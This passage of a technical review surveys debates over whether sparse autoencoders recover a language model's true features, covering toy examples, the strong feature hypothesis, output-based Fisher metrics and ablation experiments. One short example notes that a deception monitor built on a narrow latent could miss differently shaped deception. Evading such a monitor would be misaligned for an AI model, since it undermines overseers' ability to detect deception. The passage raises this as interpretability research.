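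*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the same behaviour with activations on a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the circle into progressively shorter arcs. If the circle has radius 1, the arcs are equal, and one latent is active at each point with the best possible strength, then the squared error at an angle $\theta$ from the latent's direction is $\sin^2\theta$. The average error over the circle is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. Once the arcs are short, doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, whether or not the network distinguishes the new arcs from each other. The paper warns that an SAE may use latents on a common curve in this way instead of using them for rarer features.

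This would help explain why latents keep splitting in larger dictionaries. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* treats dictionaries of different sizes as descriptions at different resolutions. A defender of SAEs can accept that, because a dictionary that divides a curve into 500 segments may still show a researcher where on the curve an activation lies, even if the network divides it differently.

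### Red squares and blue circles

The third problem is that an SAE can learn combinations of the model's features rather than the features themselves. For example, a layer might represent red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape independently, so the model's features are colour and shape. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each kind of object, because this needs only one active latent per object, while separate latents for colour and shape would need two.

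The usual sparsity penalty favours the combinations too. If red and square have perpendicular unit directions, the activation for a red square is their sum. Two separate latents would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red square" latent points along the diagonal and needs a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, so they differ only in their penalty.

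SAEs don't always learn combinations. If four colours and four shapes are active at once, describing every pair takes sixteen latents, while describing the colours and shapes separately takes eight. Apollo Research expects a well-tuned SAE to learn the separate features in a case like that. But the network might use the pairs instead of this sparser description, perhaps because they are more convenient for a later computation. One layer's activations can't show which description the network uses.

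One commenter replied that this hardly matters. If a later layer uses only "red", it has the same connection to the "red square" latent as to the "red circle" latent, and adding up the two gives the full effect of red. The commenter added that descriptions at several levels can be useful, and that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great achievement. Apollo Research answered that the same defence would work for single neurons, which describe a layer exactly. All the model's features are combinations of neurons, and the hard part is finding the right combinations. The commenter replied that people can understand "red square" but can learn very little from a list of neuron values.

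Both points seem right, for different purposes. Adding up two latents works well for checking whether a model represents something as red. But combined latents make it hard to measure how much a single variable matters for the loss. Ablating the "red square" latent removes colour and shape together, so the rise in loss reflects the importance of both.

### By-products of a computation

Some structure in a layer's activations is a side effect of how the network computes something. Apollo Research's fourth example is an MLP layer in which ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next step uses only one direction of the ten-dimensional activation, the one given by the output weights. The activations also vary along the nine dimensions perpendicular to it, which have no effect on the output, and nothing in the activations distinguishes the direction that does.

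A version with two neurons and no biases can be solved by hand. Let the input weights be 1 and −1 and both output weights be 1. The activation is then $(x, 0)$ for positive $x$ and $(0, -x)$ for negative $x$, and the output is $|x|$, a rough approximation of $x^2$. All activations lie on the two axes, so an SAE would learn the axes. Both of these directions affect the output, but the output depends only on the activation's component along the diagonal between them. Commenters who tried PCA on the ten-neuron example found two dominant components, and one of them gave a similar explanation. The same commenter pointed out that gradients solve the problem, because the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is a multiple of the output weights for every input.

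Researchers could read the output weights directly in a network this small, but not in a large one. Apollo Research imagines a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The functions' ten-dimensional subspaces have to overlap, and each subspace may contain only one direction that later layers use. An SAE's latents would probably cluster around these subspaces, so they would tend to activate on sensible-looking sets of examples. Researchers could then find the latents interpretable even if most pointed in slightly wrong directions.

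Both unused structure and misleading variance can arise in ordinary training. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small MLP that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It classified new inputs perfectly by both. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, although the network read both in the same way and needed both for its task. Because the network had just two outputs, variation outside two dimensions of that layer had no effect on them.

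An SAE trained on squared error could easily miss such a hard feature. A feature with 5% of the variance could fit inside the reconstruction error of the sparser Anthropic SAE described earlier. Intervening on the latents would not reveal the omission, because researchers usually intervene only on features that an earlier analysis found.

The gap between variance and importance in this network came partly from the order of learning, and it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. They report similar biases in transformers, but the numbers above come from a toy network and are weak evidence of how large the gap is in a language model. They also consider the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is proof that a system can compute with variables that have no simple representation,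 but it is very slow, and they suggest that such practical constraints may push learned networks towards simpler formats. They conclude that analysing representations is still useful and that the features it finds easily do affect behaviour, but they doubt that it can give a complete understanding.

An Apollo Research author made a similar concession. When a commenter suggested that the post's four problems were not a conclusive argument against decomposing activations, the author agreed and said this was why the title included "may be". Another commenter thought the criticisms were good but the title was unjustified, arguing that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction and are therefore a very good place to start. The examples show that activations alone are not enough to determine which features a network uses, but they don't show how often an SAE gets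 this wrong in a real model or whether the errors are large enough to spoil practical work.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Despite the four problems, a correct dictionary could still exist, and researchers might only need more information to find it. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the Apollo Research post, gives an example in which no correct dictionary exists.

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, where the dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a particular combination of all 50, with typical coefficients of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. Some of the model's *circuits*, groups of weights that carry out one computation, read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions. One of these might use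 furriness to infer that an animal could cause problems for people with allergies, and another might use the same "size" direction for houses and economies.

Both the animals and the attributes are features of this model, since its circuits use both. An activation $a$ can be written in terms of either:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Here $f_i$ and $c_i$ are the direction and strength of animal $i$, and $f'_j$ and $c'_j$ are those of attribute $j$. Each sum equals the whole activation, so a dictionary with all 1,050 directions at their proper strengths gives $2a$. Halving every strength brings the reconstruction back to $a$, but then the latents no longer hold the values that the circuits use. The elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant latent and half from fifty attribute latents.

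| Dictionary | Latents feeding a circuit that reads "elephant" | Latents feeding a circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | mainly 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 1 animal and 50 attributes | 1 attribute and up to 1,000 animals |

An SAE would probably learn a latent for each animal, because a text that mentions one animal would then activate one latent instead of fifty. The dictionary could reconstruct this part of the activation perfectly, and ablating any animal latent could raise the loss. But the dictionary would have no latent for size, so a researcher tracing the circuit for size would find a thousand small connections.

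The example depends on rejecting an assumption that researchers often leave unstated. They commonly assume that each feature is a single number and that a linear projection can read it. Many also assume that the features, multiplied by their directions, add up to the activation. Bushnaq points out that this third assumption doesn't follow from the first two. He guesses that features are mostly linearly readable but that the other two assumptions are false.

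Some readers objected that the animals in this example aren't real features. They argued that if "elephant" is just a combination of attributes, the attributes are the basic units and a good dictionary should contain only those. Bushnaq replied that every feature is also a combination of neurons, but that doesn't make neurons a good way to understand the model. He argued that some combinations are special because circuits read them. He also suggested a version in which each animal has an additional 50-dimensional component unrelated to its attributes. He thought the same difficulty would remain, but wanted to check.

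It is unknown whether real models look like this. Bushnaq expects this to be common because a language model seems to contain many circuits, and he sees little reason for them to share one set of directions. He offers no measurements to support this. Circuits could also share directions, since a circuit that writes a variable has to use a direction that later circuits can read.

### The strong feature hypothesis

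Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who was working on SAEs, raised a broader doubt in 2024. Smith separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent some of their variables as directions. The strong claim is that they represent all of them this way. Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" combines the strong claim with the idea that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. This matters for safety because some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger, which works only if the list can be complete.

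Smith's main argument, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it knows something without representing it explicitly anywhere. A program that chooses chess moves may well have an internal representation of the board, but we would still have to explain how it uses that representation to choose a move. Eventually the explanation has to reach a mechanism that chooses without consulting another representation. For example, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a deep search through possible continuations. A variable records the choice, but there may be none that records the reasons for it. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that a system can have knowledge it doesn't explicitly represent.

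Even a variable with its own direction may be hard to interpret alone. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, which may not correspond to anything in the input or output. A latent's role can also differ from what its strongest examples suggest. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to carry whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the examples that activated them most across a large body of text suggested something more specific.

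A list of directions could therefore be accurate in every entry and still leave out much of what the model does to produce its predictions, and so its loss, because some of the computation would lie in how the weights combine the variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. It also cites work showing that the strong claim about linear representation is false for some models.

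SAEs can still be useful despite these problems, as Smith says. Finding an explicit representation of something worrying is valuable even if other things have no explicit representation. Sharkey and colleagues also allow that confused concepts can be useful in practice. Smith later wrote that the original essay was too cautious and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong outright.

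### Recognising a feature without the dataset

Stefan Heimersheim argues that features of the model, as distinct from features of the data, should be a property of its weights, and that researchers should be able to recognise them without access to the full dataset. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues meet this requirement because each stored feature has its own column in the weight matrix.

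He proposes a challenge in which someone receives five real SAE latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell which are which. They may study the model and run it on an individual prompt, but may not look at how the latents behave across a dataset. If the real latents are the units the model computes with, the model should process them differently from the invented ones.

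He explains why he wants this with two imagined cases. In the first, a language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though nothing in its training led the model to reserve a direction for it. In the second, researchers study a model that plays *Civilization* and *Risk*, and find a latent that seems to represent strategic deception. The model actually has a more general feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception that looks different but comes from the same general feature.

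Heimersheim objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training text. He doesn't mind if an SAE misses a feature because that text never mentions the concept. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. This is the kind of omission Heimersheim accepts, so it is weak evidence for his worry, though it does show that one dictionary isn't a complete inventory of the model.

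The criterion is hard to meet, partly because the interference weights described by Olah and colleagues make it difficult to tell useful connections from accidental ones by inspection. Heimersheim acknowledges that people who use SAEs only to describe and steer activations don't need to meet it. It applies to the stronger claim that the latents are the variables the model itself uses.

### Predictions that an experiment could check

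Pushing along a dictionary's directions can have an effect even if this argument is correct. Red squares, animals and segments of a curve the model uses are all made from directions that later layers use, so a large effect from a single latent is compatible with both views. Experiments that could distinguish the two views have to look for something other than a large effect.

One way to test this is to keep the model fixed and train SAEs on its activations from different texts. If dictionaries capture the model's own features, the SAEs should agree on the directions of concepts that are common in all the texts and disagree mainly about rare ones. If dictionaries capture patterns in the data, changing how often concepts occur together should change the directions, and an SAE trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, should still produce some readable latents. Heimersheim's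 Wikipedia example would be another direct test, but it would require a model whose training text was fully known.

Researchers can also keep the activations fixed and vary how later layers use them. In the thought experiment with two upper halves, they would know which directions each half needed and could measure how close a single dictionary came to both. For colour and shape, they can change an activation from red to blue and check whether later layers respond the same way for squares and circles. A consistent response would suggest that those layers read colour separately from shape, whatever the SAE's latents look like.

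If the argument is right, training a dictionary on the model's output should also give different directions from training it on reconstruction. And if the dictionary has the wrong units, its latents should have many tangled connections to later layers, which a better decomposition would simplify. Bushnaq proposes decomposing the weights first and inferring the features from what each part reads and writes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this for a small language model, but they acknowledge that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They also note that calling the resulting parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

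## The case for defining importance by change in the output

Apollo Research wants decompositions that account for how later layers use an activation. The third view goes further and defines importance by change in the model's output. Its main argument against squared error is that distances between activations depend on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### Rescaling a layer without changing its behaviour

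The earlier thought experiment with word vectors applies to any layer. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the weights applied to them by $A^{-1}$, every prediction stays the same. But unless $A$ only rotates or reflects the space, lengths, angles and squared errors within the layer change. Picozzi concludes that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique coordinate system for its activations.

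In the earlier worked example with directions $u$ and $v$, suppose someone multiplies the component along $v$ by 20 and divides the weights applied to it by 20.

| | Direction $u$ | Direction $v$, original | Direction $v$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | 9 | 0.04 | 16 |
| G-value | 0.002 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Squared error from dropping it | 9 | 0.04 | 16 |
| KL divergence from dropping it | 0.009 nats | 0.04 nats | 0.04 nats |

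An SAE with only one latent would keep $u$ in the original network and $v$ in the rescaled one, although the two networks make identical predictions on every text. The cosine similarity between two latents also depends on the coordinates, since $u+v$ and $u-v$ are perpendicular in the original network and 174° apart in the rescaled one. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of a dictionary's capacity, which squared error allocates by Euclidean displacement in activation space.

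An obvious objection is that a trained model has one particular set of coordinates, which training doesn't pick at random. Weight decay and normalisation both restrict this kind of rescaling, and Picozzi's own measurements suggest that activation distances aren't arbitrary. Picozzi gave ten independently trained models the same 200 sentence openings, then ranked all pairs of openings by the distance between their next-token distributions and again by the distance between their mid-layer activations. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for next-token distributions and 0.62 for activations. If activation distances were accidents of each training run, the correlation for activations would be close to zero.

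The coordinate argument proves that behaviour alone cannot justify squared error, but squared error may still work well in the coordinates that training produces.

In a steering experiment on 11 models, Picozzi nudged activations in two ways to raise the odds of one continuation over another. One nudge followed the gradient, which gives the largest rise per unit of activation distance. The other followed the direction predicted to change the output least for a given rise. For the same rise in the odds, the gradient nudge changed the rest of the output about 12 times as much a quarter of the way through the network, 11 times as much halfway, and 7 times as much at three-quarter depth. So activation distance is a poor guide to output change in real coordinates too, at least for choosing how to steer. The experiment does not test whether activation distance also leads SAEs to the wrong directions.

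### Carrying the output distribution back to an earlier layer

The third view also needs a measure of distance between two next-token distributions. Chentsov's theorem, a classical result in statistics, shows that the *Fisher–Rao metric* is, up to an overall scale, the only local measure that stays the same when an outcome splits at random into several.

Suppose a token's probability $p$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$. This contributes $\epsilon^2$ to the ordinary squared distance between the distributions and $\epsilon^2/p$ to the squared Fisher–Rao distance. Now suppose the token has two interchangeable spellings, which the model picks with equal probability. Each spelling's probability rises by $\epsilon/2$, so the ordinary contribution falls to $\epsilon^2/2$, even though the split makes no substantive difference. The Fisher–Rao contribution is $2 \times (\epsilon/2)^2/(p/2)$, which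 is still $\epsilon^2/p$. For small changes, KL divergence is half the squared Fisher–Rao distance.

The choice of output distance seems to matter less than measuring outputs at all. On a set of templated prompts, agreement between models ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across the four distances Picozzi tried, including the ordinary one.

The output Fisher metric $G$ carries this measure back to an activation in an earlier layer. The earlier derivation went straight from the activation to the logits. Picozzi's version stops first at the final vector $h_L$, which makes it easier to see what a large value means. The model multiplies $h_L$ by a matrix $W_U$, with one row $w_a$ for each token $a$, to get the logits. The metric at $h_L$ is therefore

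$$H = W_U^{\mathsf T}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\right) W_U = \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim p}(w_a)$$

For a unit direction $v$, the number $v^{\mathsf T} H v$ is the variance of the logit changes that a unit push along $v$ causes, with each token weighted by its probability. A push that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its variance is zero. Raising a single logit by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 if that token had probability 0.5, but about 0.001 if it had probability 0.001.

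For an activation $h$ in an earlier layer, with $J$ now the Jacobian of $h_L$ with respect to $h$, the metric is

$$G = J^{\mathsf T} H J$$

A change of coordinates $A$ turns a small change $\delta$ into $A\delta$ and the matrix $G$ into $A^{-\mathsf T} G A^{-1}$. The factors of $A$ cancel in $\delta^{\mathsf T} G \delta$, so the predicted KL divergence does not depend on the coordinates.

A short push along an eigenvector of $G$ changes the predictions a lot if the eigenvalue is large, barely changes them if it is small, and has no effect to second order if it is zero. In the models Picozzi studied, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ was between 100,000 and 10 million times the smallest. At the final layer, the eigenvalues of $H$ fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, and the top five accounted for 55% of the total on natural text. The output is therefore far more sensitive to a few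 directions than to most others, although the remaining eigenvalues form a long tail.

But the eigenvalues also have a weakness. They give KL divergence per unit of activation distance, so they depend on the measure of distance that the third view rejects. In the example, the eigenvalues of $G$ are 0.002 and 2 in the original network but 0.002 and 0.005 in the rescaled one. If the factor had been 40 instead of 20, $u$ would have become the leading eigenvector. As Picozzi notes, a change of coordinates preserves the rank of $G$ and the set of directions with no effect, but not the nonzero eigenvalues.

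One way to avoid this problem is to multiply the G-value by the variance. For $v$, the product is 0.08 in both networks, and dropping $v$ gives a KL divergence of half that, 0.04. For many directions, the equivalent quantities are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma G$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. These eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and they measure use, as defined earlier, rather than sensitivity.

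### Predicting the damage from removing a latent

Picozzi deliberately used small steps in the earlier check of the KL formula. A second experiment tested the formula on real ablations, which can be much larger changes. It used an SAE that was trained on layer 12 of Pythia-410M and keeps the 32 strongest latents on each token.

Picozzi selected latents on one set of contexts and tested them on another, where 57 were active, giving 303 latent-context pairs. For each pair, Picozzi computed the prediction first, then set the latent to zero and measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for activation strength alone. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.069 to 0.136.

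The gap between the two correlations has a simple interpretation. For a latent with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the predicted KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12 f_i^2 \, (d_i^{\mathsf T} G\, d_i)$$

Ranking latents by strength amounts to assuming that they all have the same G-value. That assumption is wrong, since otherwise the correlations would have been equal, but it still gets the order mostly right. This gives ordinary SAEs some limited support, because strength depends only on the activations. The support is limited because, if strengths vary widely, the squared strength will dominate the ranking even when G-values also vary a good deal.

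A high correlation between predicted and measured KL divergence mostly shows that the approximation is good. Picozzi therefore also tested predictions of the share of an ablation's total effect that fell on a few tokens selected in advance. A ratio that uses $G$ predicted this share with a correlation of 0.935, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, the gradient method described earlier. Attribution patching was much better at predicting the size of the effect on those tokens, with a correlation of 0.987 against 0.525. An analyst could reasonably want to know both the share and the size.

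None of this shows that the SAE found the right directions. The formula takes a direction as given and estimates the effect of removing it. It should work about as well for a random direction, or a mixture like "cat plus car", as long as the change is small enough. The experiment did not compare decoder directions with the leading eigenvectors of $G$ or with control directions, and it covered one SAE at one layer of one model.

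Picozzi also reports that a "geometric correction" improves dictionary learning. Picozzi planted known directions in real Pythia-410M activations and trained SAEs to recover them. The correction raised the average cosine similarity between planted and learned directions from 0.167 to 0.480, with gains in all three random seeds. It also raised the share of latents that ever became active from 22% to 62%. These results are not evidence that output-based training finds better features.

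But this correction uses the metric $\mathbb{E}[aa^{\mathsf T}]$, where $a$ is the vector of latent activations. The metric measures how strongly latents activate and which ones activate together, and does not include next-token probabilities. The correction changes the training steps but keeps the usual reconstruction target. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses a similar correction, also named after Fisher, and treats it as compensation for latents that are rarely active. Picozzi says only that the sensitivity results motivate research into using $G$ to weight sparse dictionaries.

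### Choosing directions by variance and effect together

In May 2024, eight months before its post on activation-space interpretability, Apollo Research had tried to take the output into account when choosing directions. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note that many different settings of a network's weights implement the same function. They call this *degeneracy* and suspect that it hides the structure researchers are looking for. They argue that a description that stays the same under all these changes of weights should contain only what is needed to compute the function.

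They identify three sources of degeneracy:

- If activations never vary along some direction, the weights that read it can take any value.
- If later layers never respond to some direction, the weights that write to it are free, at least to second order.
- If several ReLU neurons are always on and off together, the network can exchange information among them without changing what it computes.

Two different functions can have the same average loss, so the ordinary loss cannot reliably show which weight changes leave the network's outputs the same. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a *behavioural loss*, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original. They add that KL divergence may suit language models better. The Hessian is the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues are directions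 in which the weights might change without affecting the outputs.

The full Hessian is too large to analyse, so a simplified version assumes that layers can be treated separately and that activations can be averaged independently of gradients. Each layer's part then splits into two small matrices, one for how activations vary and one for how strongly the output responds. The response matrix is closely related to $G$. It is averaged over the data and weights all outputs equally.

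The *interaction basis* is the set of directions that makes both matrices diagonal at once. The construction has two steps:

1. Rotate the activations to their principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. In these new coordinates, rotate to the eigenvectors of the response matrix, and drop the directions that have no effect on the output.

In the two-direction example, the first step gives both directions a variance of 1 and changes their G-values to 0.018 and 0.08. The second step then ranks $v$ above $u$, regardless of how $v$ was rescaled beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues answer the coordinate objection in general by proving that any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the interaction basis the same, apart from reflections, unless two eigenvalues are equal.

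*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this definition that measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. The method works backwards from the end of the network, so the measure at each layer still reflects importance at the output. Measuring the effect on the final layer directly gave similar results but needed more computation. The baseline was PCA, which uses only variance.

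On small networks, the method did roughly what its theory predicts. The researchers trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. In the final layer, PCA gave many directions that had no bearing on the answer, while the new basis did not. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions for PCA and 3 for the new basis, across all five models. The networks solve this task using waves of several frequencies, but the new basis was not consistently better than PCA at giving each frequency its own direction.

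The clearest success was on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. At each layer, the new basis put the distinction between animals and vehicles almost entirely into one direction, while PCA spread it over several. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, the accuracy of one model rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. These classifiers were weak, though, and a simple linear model on the pixels gets about 41% accuracy.

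The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions, and PCA gave similar results. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to some surnames that begin with H, but neither pattern explained the texts on which it was moderately active. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between directions in neighbouring layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1 nats, but PCA did almost as well.

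They suspect the method failed because it assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Any method based on eigenvectors has this limit, since GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions allow at most 768 eigenvectors. If the model stores thousands of features in superposition, each eigenvector has to combine many of them. SAE features also seemed more readable to the researchers than their own. The failure is therefore evidence against this way of turning output effects into directions, but weaker evidence against measuring output effects. An overcomplete version, which they propose as future work, would test that measure more fairly.

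### Whether dictionary directions line up with sensitive ones

The most direct way to connect SAEs with this view would be to measure the overlap between their decoder directions and the leading eigenvectors of $G$ or of the Hessian. A limited search, mostly of papers since June 2025, found no such measurement, though older work may contain one. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work. It analyses 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, defines the same matrix $G$, and points out the mismatch between $G$ and the squared error that SAEs minimise. But it does not compute $G$, and it leaves the use of $G$ in feature learning to future work.

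The measurement looks feasible for small models. Picozzi diagonalised matrices of this kind directly for activations with up to 1,024 dimensions. Numerical precision matters, because directions computed in a low-precision format agreed poorly with those computed in standard precision.

The result would be harder to interpret. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 6.5% of its squared length in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors, so a decoder direction with 30% would clearly be aligned with that space. But real activations might also be aligned with it, and an SAE could inherit the alignment just by reconstructing them. The eigenvectors also depend on the coordinates, so a convincing study would repeat the comparison with $\Sigma G$. Perturbation tests avoid the eigenvectors by pushing activations along dictionary and control directions and comparing the effects.

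High overlap may not be the right goal. If a dictionary's 65,000 latents all lay in a 50-dimensional space, many of them would be nearly parallel. Averaging $G$ over ordinary text would also give little weight to latents that are rarely active but important when they are.

### Local, dependent on context, and blind to units

The formula only describes small changes. As Picozzi made the steering interventions larger, the measured advantage of the output-based direction fell from 92% of its predicted value to 86% and then 76%. Thresholds could cause larger errors, because an inactive feature can have a G-value close to zero even though a large intervention would activate it.

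$G$ also differs for every token because it depends on both the activation and the model's current prediction. Zaher and colleagues note that two activations can be close together in ordinary distance and far apart under $G$, or the reverse. Averaging $G$ over text gives a single matrix, but that matrix may not suit other text. Picozzi tested this by learning steering updates on one set of prompts and measuring the disturbance they caused on another. Using $G$ from the first set caused at least twice as much disturbance as using $G$ from the second. In all 24 settings, the updates still produced the intended change on average on prompts that Picozzi had not used to learn them.

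Another gap is that $G$, as Picozzi defines it, concerns only the next token. Halfway through a sentence, a model may store a name that it will need ten tokens later. The direction that holds the name could have almost no effect on the current prediction, so it would count as unimportant until the model uses the name. Researchers can account for such delayed effects by adding up KL divergences over later positions, which takes more computation.

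Mixtures like "cat plus car" would remain a problem even with a perfect measure of output change. If later layers respond equally strongly to "cat" and "car", with no interaction, every direction in the plane they span has the same G-value. If activations also vary equally in every direction of the plane, $\Sigma G$ can't separate the features from the mixtures either. Picozzi accepts a version of this point, saying that the metric measures a feature's consequences but does not explain what the feature represents.

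Sparsity can supply the missing preference. If most texts mention a cat or a car but not both, a sparse dictionary will favour two separate directions, because each text then needs only one latent. Training sparse dictionaries on the model's output relies on this reasoning. The training preserves the information that affects the output, and sparsity determines how that information is divided among latents. Apollo Research's objection about red squares and blue circles still applies, since the sparsest description of that information may differ from the one the model computes with.

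## Does the model respond more to dictionary directions than to random ones?

Picozzi's ablation experiment had no control directions, so it could not show whether an SAE's directions affect the output more than other directions would. Earlier experiments compared the effect of changing an activation along a dictionary direction with the effect of changing it by the same distance along some other direction. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. The conclusions changed several times, mainly because researchers kept finding faults in their controls.

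### Early comparisons

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents with principal components on a task in which a language model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Editing SAE latents located the variables behind the model's answer more precisely than earlier decompositions did. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, though, because a layer has only as many of them as it has dimensions.

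*How Strongly do Dictionary Learning Features Influence Model Behavior?* (Lindsey, April 2024) compared the effects of moving activations along SAE directions and along other directions. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, Lindsey took tokens where it was active, set its strength to zero or twice its value, ran the rest of the model and recorded the rise in loss. The controls moved the activation the same distance in other directions. Some used random directions, but these are a weak control, so Lindsey also included a stronger one. Changing the latents affected the model more than chance would predict, and Lindsey tentatively concluded that SAE directions are "high-leverage 'levers' for influencing model outputs".

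Ablating a latent and doubling it move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. For small moves, the two should cause the same KL divergence, because the second-order formula squares the change. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) summarises results from Lindsey in which ablation did significantly more damage than doubling, and merely weakening a latent did almost as much as ablating it. Ablation probably does more damage than doubling because it removes information that later layers need on that token, while doubling leaves the information in place. This asymmetry later mattered for the choice of control.

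### Reconstructions that did more damage than noise

A month before Lindsey's report, Wes Gurnee had found that replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. Both replacements have the same squared error, but over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, and raised loss two to four times as much. The result seemed to count against SAEs. For SAEs trained on attention layers, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

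SAEs tend to return vectors that are too short, but the gap remained when Gurnee controlled for length. It also appeared when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come from errors accumulating across many tokens. The size of the gap varied a lot between reconstructions. When Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each, some did about as much damage as the random points and others did far more.

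One explanation is that SAEs leave out features the model uses. The sparsity penalty discourages SAEs from representing features that are present on many tokens, and a dictionary may also be too small to include every feature. A reconstruction could then lack a whole feature, whereas random noise distorts every feature slightly without removing any. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also thought the gap was a sign of systematic errors.

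A commenter used the theory of computation in superposition to offer an explanation that favours SAEs. If an SAE has found the model's true directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error is a combination of a few true directions. An error of length $\epsilon$ spread evenly over 40 nearly perpendicular directions changes the reading along each by $\epsilon/\sqrt{40}$, or about $0.16\epsilon$. In the earlier example with 20,000 directions, random noise of the same length changed a typical reading by $0.04\epsilon$ and the most affected one by about $0.15\epsilon$. Thresholds that filter out the noise could therefore let the SAE's error through. If so, we should expect high KL divergence even from a dictionary with the right directions, as long as its encoder is imperfect.

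Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated. If the theory were right, reconstructions should nearly always do much more damage than noise, and many didn't. The commenter suggested that a cleaner test would be to change the strengths of the active latents slightly and see whether this did more damage than random noise of the same length.

Under both explanations, the SAE's error lies in directions that affect the output unusually strongly. Other commenters suspected that the random points, not the SAE's error, were unusual, because a random direction mostly leads to regions that activations never reach and later layers may not respond to.

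### Plateaus around real activations

In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim, with advice from Jake Mendel, published the experiments on plateaus and sensitive directions mentioned in the earlier section on computation in superposition. The experiments used 10-token texts and changed the last token's activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small.

Heimersheim tested for plateaus by rotating activations towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40° when the starting point was a real activation, but there was no such plateau when it was an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution. Heimersheim tested for sensitive directions by moving real activations towards either other real activations or artificial ones with the same covariance as real ones. Moves towards real activations changed the predictions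 sooner.

The second comparison was meant to study feature directions without relying on an SAE. If an activation is a sum of features, the difference between two real activations should consist of a couple of hundred features, about half of them with negative coefficients. A move along this difference should therefore be more concentrated on features than a random move.

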